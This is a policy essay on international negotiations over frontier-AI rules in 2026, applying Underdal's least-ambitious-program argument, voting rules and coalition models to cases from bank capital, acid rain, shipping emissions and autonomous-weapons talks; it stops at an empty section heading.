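The first agreement on AI between the American and Chinese leaders was narrow. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this pledge for its own forces in 2022, and neither government is known to have wanted to let AI make that decision. The agreement probably required little sacrifice from either government, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept if a rule demanded more.

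President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington meeting, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the problem. On 24 September Trump said that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He attributed the same position to China, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

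On AI, the U.S. and China agreed to an incident channel and a planned dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in the preparatory meetings Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, so the American government wanted something from the talks. It is hard to measure what it obtained, because it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The one-page Chinese statement on the summit had few details, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026).

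Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have fallen short of an agreed standard, but it would have been a step towards the testing rules in many treaty proposals.

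In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

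Bessent was more definite the next day, in a week when his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording, as reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves open how strict the agreement is. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" and at another only major military actions. A weapon that chose its own targets would violate the broader version but might well satisfy the narrower one if a human had ordered the operation. Neither version would cover how companies develop and test civilian models.

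Judging only by their public statements, China wanted more than the United States did and gave way. Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. But it is unclear from that call which tests China would require or whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. If Trump described the Chinese position correctly in September, both governments were content to leave things as they were, and neither vetoed something the other wanted.

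China can support strict rules without risk as long as the United States is sure to refuse them. In the worked example, suppose everyone knows that C will not sign anything above 4. A can then declare its support for a standard of 12, or of 20, which is above its own limit of 16, because nobody will ever ask it to sign either. A could make this declaration whether it strongly wants protection, wants to embarrass C, or is completely indifferent.

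Xi may be sincere, but nobody has tested his position. A draft treaty with specific requirements, or an offer to accept inspection on Chinese territory if the United States did the same, would be better evidence of his sincerity than a speech. China's absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence against his sincerity. American reluctance did not prevent others from signing, but a government may stay out of a declaration for reasons unrelated to its strictness, such as who drafted it.

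The same doubt applies to America's allies. A European government that praises a global treaty on frontier AI is currently unlikely to have to submit its own developers or security services to one. When the EU negotiated a treaty that might have covered national security, its members would not accept that coverage.

### The least willing party in December 2026

The United States currently appears to be the party least willing to accept binding global rules for frontier developers. Its president has openly rejected such rules, and according to The Straits Times he was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The strictest global standard his government would accept may therefore be close to no standard at all, although it is evidently more willing to accept an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

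The United States is not the least willing party on every subject. In the Council of Europe negotiations, the EU was less willing to regulate national security uses, and China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds, which the United States did. American policy has also moved in three years from signing the Bletchley Park declaration to openly opposing global regulation, and it could change again. As long as the United States refuses, it is hard to tell how much other states would accept. If it changed its position, another state might turn out to be nearly as reluctant.

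The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump announced on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Nothing in the preparations points to a safety standard. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the American hosts had stripped down the group's agenda. The cover of a preview volume, *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026), lists growth, energy and technology as the themes, and includes "supporting super intelligence" under technology. Trump and Xi could still make a bilateral announcement, but they have also left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for the same meeting.

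On 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. If the framework needs American consent, it will probably contain very little, judging by the record so far. Other states could negotiate it without the United States, but they have not yet had to show how strict a rule they would accept themselves.

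## Voting rules, indispensable parties and the fallback when talks fail

In Underdal's argument, the least willing party has power because every significant party must consent and because each state acts alone if the talks fail. Each premise is sometimes false. Hovi and Sprinz identify four limits of Underdal's law, which concern majority voting, existing agreements, proposals to weaken a rule, and the order of votes. What the United States could block in AI talks depends partly on such rules and partly on whether a standard would still work without US participation.

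### How often everyone must consent

Hovi and Sprinz take their figures from the International Regimes Database, which covers environmental regimes. The database records both the decision rule a treaty sets and the one its members use.

| Decision rule | Formal rule (1,634 cases) | Rule in practice (1,291 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 27% | 21% |
| Consensus | 20% | 58% |
| Qualified majority (more than a bare majority) | 22% | 8% |
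| Simple majority | 3% | 1% |
| Other voting | 3% | 0% |
| Right to opt out or object | 10% | 7% |
| No decision rule | 14% | 3% |

Unanimity or consensus is the formal rule in 47 per cent of the cases and the practice in 79 per cent. The cases are parts of regimes, some with several rules, so these are not percentages of treaties. Underdal's premise describes diplomats' practice much better than their treaties' formal rules. About a quarter of the formal rules provide for a majority vote, but members decide that way in fewer than one case in ten.

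The talks on a plastics treaty show how a voting rule can go unused. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort. *The Consensus Syndrome*, an essay Løvold wrote shortly before the August 2025 session, recounts how Saudi Arabia and other plastic producers tried to remove that option. They failed, but the dispute was so bitter that other delegations stopped raising the subject, and the talks went on as if consensus were required. Løvold, an adviser to the advocacy group Lex International, thinks environmental diplomats treat voting as a taboo.

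In Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, however, the environmental lawyer David Azoulay argues that the mere possibility of a vote gives countries a reason to negotiate. A government that expects to lose may settle before a vote is called, and the database would then record a consensus. The 79 per cent therefore probably overstates how often a reluctant party has a real veto. But the threat of a vote has to be credible, and in the plastics talks it evidently was not.

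Changing the voting rule can lead to a stricter agreement. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree on emission rules that would have required catalytic converters in small cars, because a sizeable group of them objected and the decision had to be unanimous. The European Community then moved to majority voting on these rules and adopted a strict standard. Hovi and Sprinz acknowledge that other factors helped. One must have been that no government was going to leave the Community over this issue.

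### When the fallback is an existing agreement

Once a rule exists, a veto can protect it. To impose economic sanctions, the United Nations Security Council needs at least nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Any permanent member could have stopped the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Lifting them required a new decision under the same rule, so any permanent member could then keep them in force. Hovi and Sprinz describe this as transferring the final word from the sceptics to the proponents.

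A similar shift can happen without a veto. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, members need a two-thirds majority both to ban trade in a species and to end the ban. Once a ban is in place, just over a third of the votes can keep it.

Unanimity also works against governments that want to weaken a rule. At the conference on the European Union's treaties in 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group that wanted to restrict the European Court of Justice. One proposal would have made governments liable for breaking Community law only when the breach was grave and manifest. Amending the treaties required every government's agreement, and the proposals failed. The same requirement would have let Britain block any attempt to give the court more power.

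The drafters of an AI treaty could use this effect by setting limits on training that have no expiry date. The least willing party can end a three-year limit by refusing to renew it, but a permanent limit stays in force if even the most willing party alone refuses to abolish it. However, a permanent limit on computation becomes less strict as algorithms improve, so members would have to keep lowering it, and under unanimity the least willing party could refuse.

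### The order of the votes

The last of the four limits concerns which proposal comes to a vote first. Suppose A and C from the earlier worked example are the only parties, both must agree, and the two proposals are a standard of 3 and a standard of 2. A gains 19.5 from a standard of 3 and 14 from a standard of 2, while C gains 1.5 from a standard of 3 and 2 from a standard of 2. Each gains zero if both proposals fail, so both prefer either standard to none.

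The party whose favourite option is voted on last gets its way. If the vote on 3 comes first, C vetoes it, knowing that A will then face a choice between 2 and nothing and will accept 2. If the vote on 2 comes first, A vetoes it, knowing that C will then face a choice between 3 and nothing and will accept 3.

Hovi and Sprinz conclude that the least ambitious program does not necessarily win under unanimity. In one of their cases, one party considers the weak proposals worse than no agreement, perhaps because a weak AI treaty would reassure the public without making anyone safer. That party vetoes all the weak proposals, and the others accept the most ambitious proposal because it is the only one left that they prefer to no agreement.

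Both results are correct and consistent with Underdal's sentence, because in each case the least willing party accepts the winning standard. C would not sign a standard of 5 under any order of votes. The order affects only where below C's acceptance limit the parties end up.

The model also assumes that a rejected proposal stays rejected. In a real negotiation the chair can bring it back, so A's veto of the weaker text works only if C believes that A would not accept that text later. Negotiators usually start with a strong text and soften it until nobody objects, an order that suits the reluctant party.

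### Power behind consensus in the trade talks

Consensus makes states formally equal but can hide very unequal bargaining. Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied decisions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members launched rounds of talks by bargaining within the legal rules, with fairly balanced results, but closed them through bargaining in which strong states used power from outside the rules. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda throughout. Steinberg argues that they kept the consensus rule partly because it helped them learn what other members would accept, and he calls the practice "organized hypocrisy".

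The end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, shows how such power can change the fallback. Many developing countries did not want the round's new rules on intellectual property, and under the old GATT they might have refused them and kept their existing trading rights. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported an American and European plan to end this option. The two would write the new agreements into the GATT if they could gather enough votes, and invite countries that refused them to withdraw. Otherwise, the Americans and Europeans threatened to leave the GATT themselves.

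The negotiators created a new organisation, the WTO. According to Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, governments had to accept its treaty as a whole, with 17 trade agreements attached and no reservations. Raghavan (1994), in *US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947*, reported that the United States would give 60 days' notice of leaving the old agreement, the GATT, as soon as Congress had approved the new treaty. Every other delegation wanted a transition in which both agreements applied. A country that rejected the package could have stayed in the GATT, but the largest members would no longer have had obligations to that country under it.

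Underdal allowed for this kind of pressure. In the worked example, if C lost 6 by refusing, its acceptance limit would rise from 4 to 6. C would consent, but it might end up worse off than before the talks began, which fits Steinberg's finding about consensus reached through power.

Coercion explains only part of the outcome. Wolfe points out that the developing countries also gained rules they wanted in other parts of the package, and argues that members partly persuaded one another. But consent obtained this way does not guarantee that countries will put much effort into complying. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, notes that most developing countries would have preferred not to have the intellectual property agreement, and that compliance with it has been a major problem.

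### Objecting without blocking in the climate talks

The chair's reading of the word "consensus" matters too. The members of the United Nations climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which the convention does not define. Rietig, Peringer and colleagues (2023), in *Unanimity or standing aside?*, found that most chairs treat any objection as a veto. At a 2019 meeting in Bonn, for example, a chair proposed continuing a stalled discussion without observers but dropped the idea when one delegation objected.

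In usual United Nations practice, only a formal objection prevents consensus. A state can therefore "stand aside" by recording its disagreement and letting the decision pass. Rietig and colleagues recommend that chairs openly ask objectors whether they will stand aside. States would be expected to block only decisions that threatened the purpose or integrity of the negotiations.

Chairs have sometimes gone further and ignored an objection. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia formally opposed the final agreements. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto over the other 193, and declared the text adopted. In Doha in 2012, the chair brought down the gavel without letting Russia speak. In Paris in 2015, Nicaragua could speak only after the Paris Agreement was adopted.

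Bolivia objected in Cancún because it thought the agreements did not go far enough. Overruling it helped a weaker text pass, so the chair did not defeat the least willing party there. The Russian case comes closer to that. At the next session, in June 2013, Russia blocked the opening of part of the talks, and Rietig and colleagues suggest this may have been retaliation for being overruled.

Standing aside lets a government yield with dignity on something it can tolerate, but it helps little when a government has instructions to block. A chair can probably overrule such a government only if most delegations badly want the text and can do without the objector's cooperation. A chair would be very unlikely to overrule the United States or China, as Espinosa did Bolivia, on a text that limited their AI developers.

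### The autonomous weapons talks

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on new rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres had asked states to launch such negotiations by the end of the year.

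Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a week of talks weakened a proposed negotiating mandate. Early in the week a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed softer alternatives to all the main terms. On Friday night the majority offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three the states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

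This order of votes favours the reluctant party, because each time Russia refused a version, it could expect a weaker one to follow. The majority could have broken the pattern by declaring the weakest mandate it would accept, but it would have had to be willing to end the conference with nothing.

This negotiation gives Underdal's law its clearest support among the recent AI negotiations, because there is a record of what the more willing states proposed, what they gave up, and whose objection they were trying to meet. Løvold's group campaigns for a treaty, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. The evidence about the United States is thinner, since Løvold and other campaigners say that it worked to weaken the text, but the specific refusals in his account of the last night are Russian.

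The episode does not show how strict a treaty the majority would have signed, since a government can favour negotiations and then resist a ban on a weapon it wants to buy. According to Løvold, the majority accepted the weak mandate to win the support of Russia and the United States. Consensus did not force them to accept it, because they could have taken the subject to another forum. European negotiators made a similar choice when they weakened the Council of Europe convention to get an American signature.

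### Which states are indispensable to an AI standard

Underdal later argued that only a party the agreement cannot work without has a real veto, and this holds under any voting rule. Under a strict reading of consensus, Nicaragua can stop the adoption of a climate text, but the other countries could carry out the same policies anyway. The United States has no vote in the Council of Europe, but if it refused to regulate its own developers, a treaty on frontier models would have very little to regulate.

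Whether a state is indispensable depends on the standard. A state's refusal can defeat a standard when the regulated activity takes place on its territory, when a rival will accept the standard only if that state does too, or when it controls something the others need for checking or enforcement. The following judgements are based on where developers and suppliers are in late 2026.

| Standard | Refusal that would probably defeat it | Refusal that would weaken it |
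|---|---|---|
| Limit on the most capable models | United States or China | Other states with very large data centres |
| Mutual inspection of data centres | United States or China | States that make the chips, if inspectors rely on them |
| Denial of advanced chips to non-members | United States, the Netherlands, or another state with an irreplaceable supplier | States that could resell chips |
| Protection of model weights | United States | China |
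| Incident reporting | Possibly the United States | China and states with smaller developers |

A limit on the most capable models is the hardest of these to establish without both powers. If the United States refused, most of the leading developers could carry on as before. If China refused, its developers could catch up with and overtake American ones, and an American government would be unlikely to accept that. France or Canada could refuse without defeating the limit, as long as their developers stayed well below it and other developers did not move there to escape it.

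The number of indispensable parties also depends on how strict the limit is. Few countries could train a model above the threshold for a ban in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty. The lowest proposed threshold would cover models on the scale of GPT-2, which developers in many countries could train. Any of those countries could then host work that others had restricted. A very low threshold would therefore give more states a de facto veto, as would cheaper training over time.

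Inspection depends on the same two governments because neither is likely to open its data centres unless the other does. Chip denial, however, requires Dutch cooperation. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its machines freely to non-members, those countries could eventually produce their own advanced chips, and Belfield's proposed import ban would lose much of its force. A small state with no leading AI developer can therefore be indispensable to enforcing rules on frontier models.

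A standard for protecting model weights can start with fewer parties. Better security at American companies would make the leading models harder to steal whether or not China adopted the same standard. If China did adopt it, Chinese models would be better protected too, except those whose developers publish the weights.

Incident reporting has the fewest indispensable parties. A warning from Canada about a dangerous malfunction is useful to Japan even if China reports nothing, and each new member adds information. The United States comes closest to being indispensable, because without it the system would miss many incidents at the most advanced developers. But if the US government stayed out, American companies could still report directly, just as three of them signed the Paris Call without their government.

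The United States rejects global limits on developers, the standard for which its consent matters most. It has accepted an incident channel, which is the kind of standard that depends least on US support.

### What a better voting rule could change

Suppose that A, B and C replace unanimity with majority voting. B now has the deciding vote, so they adopt its favourite standard, 5. C loses 2.5. If C would lose more than that by leaving the treaty, it stays, and the total gain is higher than at 4, the standard under unanimity. If C would lose nothing by leaving, it leaves. A and B can keep the standard between themselves if it works without C. If C is indispensable, they are left with no effective standard.

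A voting rule can therefore push an indispensable party past its acceptance limit only as long as the party would lose more by leaving. Britain and the other members of the European Community would have lost a great deal, because leaving meant losing the common market. Members of the International Whaling Commission have much less to lose. The commission can amend its catch limits by a three-fourths majority, but Japan left in 2019, after years of failing to win approval for commercial whaling, and resumed it in its own waters.

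In the trade talks, the United States was the power that could leave other states worse off if they refused. On limits for frontier AI, it is the reluctant party, and other states have much less ability to do the same to it. The EU could make access to its market depend on compliance, but no AI treaty currently exists whose benefits the United States would lose by walking out.

Powerful states can also refuse to join a body in which others could outvote them, and the voting systems they have accepted tend to protect them. The permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of the votes for some decisions, and Hovi and Sprinz, writing in 2006, put the American share at 17 per cent, which is enough to block them. If the United States and China accepted majority voting on AI limits, they would probably demand a similar safeguard, which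 would restore the veto of the least willing indispensable party.

Majority voting would still help with standards that need fewer parties. It would stop a state with no leading developer from weakening an incident-reporting treaty that the others could run without that state. It could also help a treaty keep up with technology, because a government that values the treaty as a whole may accept being outvoted on a somewhat lower computing threshold rather than leave. The ozone regime allows amendments by a three-fourths majority when consensus fails.

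Guzman would go further and give more weight to non-binding standards that international organisations adopt without every state's consent. He accepts that states may ignore such rules, but argues that a rule can do good even if compliance is imperfect, as the prohibition of war crimes does although armies often break it. An international body could adopt a common testing standard in this way, over American objections. Developers might follow the standard to satisfy customers or foreign regulators, and later negotiators would have a specific text to make binding. The standard could not stop a company from training a more capable model if the company's own government wanted that model built.

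## Coalitions that go ahead without the reluctant

States that want a stricter standard than the least willing party will sign can form a leader coalition and adopt one among themselves. The reluctant party can't veto the standard because the members don't ask for its consent. If the standard won't work well enough without that party, the members also have to make staying out worse for it than joining. They might close their markets to its firms or refuse to sell those firms something they can't easily get elsewhere.

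### How large the penalty must be

In the worked example, A, B and C together do best at a standard of 5, where C loses 2.5. If the standard applies to all three or to none, C neither gains nor loses when it refuses. A penalty of 2.5 for refusing therefore makes C indifferent, and a slightly larger one makes joining its better choice.

If A and B adopt the standard of 5 by themselves, C still gets half its usual benefit, because careful developers in A and B are less likely to cause accidents that cross its border. That half is worth 5, and C takes on no burden to get it. Joining would turn C's gain of 5 into a loss of 2.5, so the penalty must exceed 7.5, three times as much as before. Economists call this free riding, because C benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing to them.

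| Standard (s) | C's gain if it joins | C's gain if it stays out | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 6.5 | −8.1 | 6.5 | 14.6 |

C would have signed any standard up to 4 in an all-or-nothing negotiation. Once A and B are sure to go ahead, C gains nothing by joining, even at its preferred standard of 2. A coalition that moves first and cannot penalise outsiders can therefore have fewer participants than a slower negotiation would have produced.

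A and B also need a reason to want C in. If they lost nothing from C's absence, there would be no point in pressing C to join, because the three states would gain 45 in total with C outside and only 37.5 with C inside. Suppose instead that A and B lose a quarter of their benefit while C stays out, perhaps because C's developers can still cause harm abroad. A's gain then falls from 27.5 to 17.5, and B's from 12.5 to 6.25. Their joint loss of 16.25 is more than the 7.5 that C gains by staying out, so pressure makes sense if it does little harm itself. A threat that works does little harm, but a trade ban that A and B actually have to impose usually hurts their own firms as well.

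### The case for starting small, and the objection

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the best-known argument for starting with the willing. In their model, a regime that begins with the most committed states, and admits others as their preferences move closer, reaches deeper cooperation than one that includes everybody from the start. The example suggests one reason. A and B, on their own, would choose a standard of 6.5. If C wants to join later, it has to accept 6.5, because A would like 8 and will veto any reduction. If C had been a founding member, it would have kept the standard at 4 or below.

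Victor made a different case for small groups in a 2006 article on climate cooperation. He wanted to begin with the countries that matter most to the problem, because a few governments can work out detailed, reciprocal bargains that nearly two hundred cannot. For AI, a group chosen for willingness might include the EU's members, Britain, Canada and Japan, while one chosen for importance would start with the United States and China and so include the least willing party.

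The main objection to both is that coalitions tend to unravel. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how large a coalition can be if members are free to leave. He called a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version of his model has many identical countries that suffer from one another's pollution. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 1 to every country, and removing q units costs the country that does it q²/2. A country acting alone removes 1 unit. The members of a coalition also count the benefits to one another, so in a coalition of four each removes 4 units, at a cost of 8.

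If one of the four leaves, the remaining three cut back to 3 units each and the leaver removes only 1. The four countries' total removal falls from 16 to 10, so the leaver loses 6 in benefit. But its own costs fall from 8 to 0.5, a saving of 7.5, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, a leaver would lose 4 and save 4, so it has no reason to leave. No larger coalition survives, whether ten or two hundred countries share the problem. Barrett found bigger stable coalitions under other assumptions, but mainly where cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway.

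The same temptation could break up the coalition of A and B. If A would keep a standard of 5 by itself, and B could enjoy half the benefit of that standard without meeting it, B would gain 12.5 outside the coalition, compared with at most 12.5 inside it.

The disagreement is largely about whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. A trade bloc can deny outsiders its tariff cuts, but countries that reduce air pollution cannot stop their neighbours from benefiting. AI standards vary in how widely their benefits spread. A developer that secures its model weights mainly protects its own property and its country's lead. A limit on training the most dangerous models protects people everywhere, including in countries that reject it, so a coalition for training limits needs a heavier penalty for staying out than one for security. Members can add a benefit they can withhold, such as trade,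 as the ozone treaty's members did.

### Bank capital, 1987 and 1988

Bank regulators require banks to hold capital, funds of their own that can absorb losses. More capital makes a bank safer but raises its costs, so a government that sets stricter rules than others puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad. American regulators faced this problem in January 1986, when they proposed tying capital requirements to the riskiness of a bank's assets and their banks protested. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the Group of Ten countries and Luxembourg, had made little progress on a common rule. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), a study of Japan's role, describes how the Americans turned instead to the Bank of England, which wanted to counter a rival standard emerging in the European Community. London's banks were also under pressure from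 Japanese competitors that held very little capital.

US federal banking regulators and the Bank of England began negotiating in autumn 1986 and published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. It contained a common definition of capital and five risk weights, from 0 to 100 per cent (Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board, *Joint News Release*, 1987). The regulators intended to set a common minimum ratio but had not yet chosen one. They hoped that other countries would follow their approach (Bank of England, *Agreed proposal of the US Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities and the BoE*, 1987).

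They mostly had Japan in mind. Japanese banks did more than a third of international lending, and seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese. The president of the Bank of Boston complained that the proposal left out Japanese banks. American banks could accept a stricter rule much more easily if their rivals had to obey it too, so the US government had a commercial as well as a regulatory reason to widen the coalition.

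The leverage came from access to the New York and London markets. According to Tamura, Japanese banks saw the proposal as a threat to shut them out of both, which would have been disastrous for their foreign business. Japan was isolated when the Basel Committee took up the proposal in April 1987. Japan wanted banks to count 70 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The American, British and German regulators objected, the Americans and British because share prices were too volatile.

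Japan still had some bargaining power. In June its officials showed an American delegation that the proposed formula made Japanese banks look much weaker than American ones, even though Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest rating and had downgraded many of the big American banks. The Americans dropped their blanket opposition, and in September the three countries settled on 45 per cent. In July 1988 the full committee adopted the Basel Capital Accord, which set minimum capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The coalition had turned a bilateral proposal into a standard for the main banking countries in only eighteen months.

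Scholars disagree about how much of this was coercion. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that American policymakers designed the accord to shift costs onto Japanese banks. Tamura points out that Japan's finance ministry wanted its banks to hold more capital anyway and used the foreign pressure to achieve this at home. The banks became less resistant partly because a booming stock market made the standard look easy to meet. Quillin also disputes that the accord was forced on Japan and notes that investors in the late 1980s regarded it as a victory for Japanese banks.

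Tamura's evidence makes it unlikely that Japan was purely coerced. Japan's banks were reluctant but its regulators were not, so the coalition had an ally inside the country. Fear of losing two markets discouraged refusal, and the concession on shareholdings made the rules easier to accept. But the concession left the banks exposed to falling share prices, and much of what they had counted as capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market lost about half its value after 1989. Tamura also finds that throughout the 1990s Japan applied the rules in ways that fell short of their spirit.

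### Sulphur from power stations, 1988

In 1983 the European Commission proposed a directive to limit pollution from large power stations and industrial boilers. West Germany adopted strict national rules that year, and in 1985 about twenty states signed a separate protocol to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent by 1993. Britain refused to sign the protocol, but the others could go ahead without it. The directive needed the consent of every member state, so the willing governments could not adopt it without the reluctant ones.

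Britain was at first one of several reluctant members. While it chaired the Council of Ministers in late 1986, it proposed an eventual cut in sulphur of at least 60 per cent, which a number of countries found too onerous, the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). By 1988 the others had dropped their objections. Before the Council met that June, a letter written inside the British government described the country as "isolated" and the only one unable to accept the sulphur targets for existing plants (Margaret Thatcher Foundation).

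Britain then gave way. It agreed that in 1993, 1998 and 2003 its existing large plants would emit at least 20, 40 and 60 per cent less sulphur, respectively, than they had in 1980. It also accepted smaller cuts in nitrogen oxides. The minister who reported the deal in Hansard's *Environment Council* said it had taken four and a half years and would require a very substantial effort beyond Britain's existing programme. The ministers then formally adopted the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 November 1988* (1988).

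The other members had threatened no trade measure, so the penalty for refusing was political. It is hard to judge how much that penalty contributed to Britain's change of position. According to the letter, both political and scientific pressure were mounting. Better evidence about acid rain could have changed Britain's position even if other members had also refused. Britain's hard line at an earlier meeting had also won concessions, according to the letter.

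The final terms were also easier for Britain than for West Germany and France, which took on cuts of 40, 60 and 70 per cent by the same dates. Underdal's argument concerns a single standard for everyone, and the directive avoided the limit he describes partly by setting different standards for different countries. In the worked example, C could sign at 4 while A and B went to 6.5. Different standards suit pollution, where each country's cut helps regardless of what the others do, but they suit limits on dangerous AI models less well because developers would tend to train those models in the country with the loosest limit.

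### The shipping carbon price, 2025 and 2026

In the banking and sulphur cases, the willing states pressured the reluctant one. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, the reluctant side pressured the willing states.

In April 2025, 63 states backed the Net-Zero Framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The framework set two tiers of targets for cutting the emissions intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units" to finance a fund helping developing countries clean up their shipping. Many island states already saw this as a compromise, because they had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

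The United States rejected the plan. In August 2025 four members of President Trump's cabinet declared that the country would accept no environmental agreement that unduly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, a week before the planned adoption, the government threatened states that planned to vote for it. It said it might bar their ships from American ports, restrict visas and impose sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies, Reuters reported (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025). It was also considering extra port fees and penalties in government contracts, according to Supply Chain Dive.

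Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that the members voted 57 to 49 on 17 October to adjourn for a year, and describes the result as a victory for Saudi Arabia.

The plan survived for most of 2026. After a session that ended on 1 May, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). In September, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the framework was still largely intact, although the United States and several oil producers had tried to weaken it.

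The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had reserved 4 December 2026 for a session that could adopt its Net-Zero Framework. On 30 November it ruled out a vote by giving that day to its regular committee instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By the end of the week, members had approved the outline of a weaker replacement.

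Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an outline that replaces two schedules of cuts with one, at least at first, and leaves the size of the cuts open. Shipping companies that miss their targets could invest in clean-shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks will resume in April 2027, but MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States still rejects any global levy and prefers a voluntary reward scheme.

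This is a fairly clear case of willing states giving up provisions to satisfy reluctant ones. Most countries, including the EU's members, China and Brazil, supported the original framework, and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to differences with a handful of countries. Yet the United States had no formal veto, because the IMO can adopt such rules by a two-thirds majority. It was also not indispensable in Underdal's sense, since few of the world's merchant ships fly the American flag and port inspectors elsewhere could have checked most of the fleet.

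Its power came from its ability to punish willing states. Suppose that a fourth state, D, joins the worked example with a b of 3. D gains only 2.5 from a standard of 5, so C can turn it against the standard with a threat slightly larger than that. Turning B would take a threat of more than 12.5, and turning A more than 27.5. Where a majority decides, C can concentrate its threats on lukewarm supporters like D and leave the enthusiasts alone.

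No one knows how many votes the threats changed. The 63 states in April and the 49 in October were voting on different questions, since a government could support the plan and still want another year. Dominguez also blamed changes of government and unexpected conflicts. Gao reports that he said this December that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. A majority that can win a vote may hold back if it needs the losing states to carry out the result.

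Willing governments can still act regionally. The EU has charged large ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global measure to replace such charges so that its members don't pay twice for the same emissions. A regional rule can therefore lead some regulated firms to support a global one, even when a powerful government remains opposed.

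### An AI coalition without the United States

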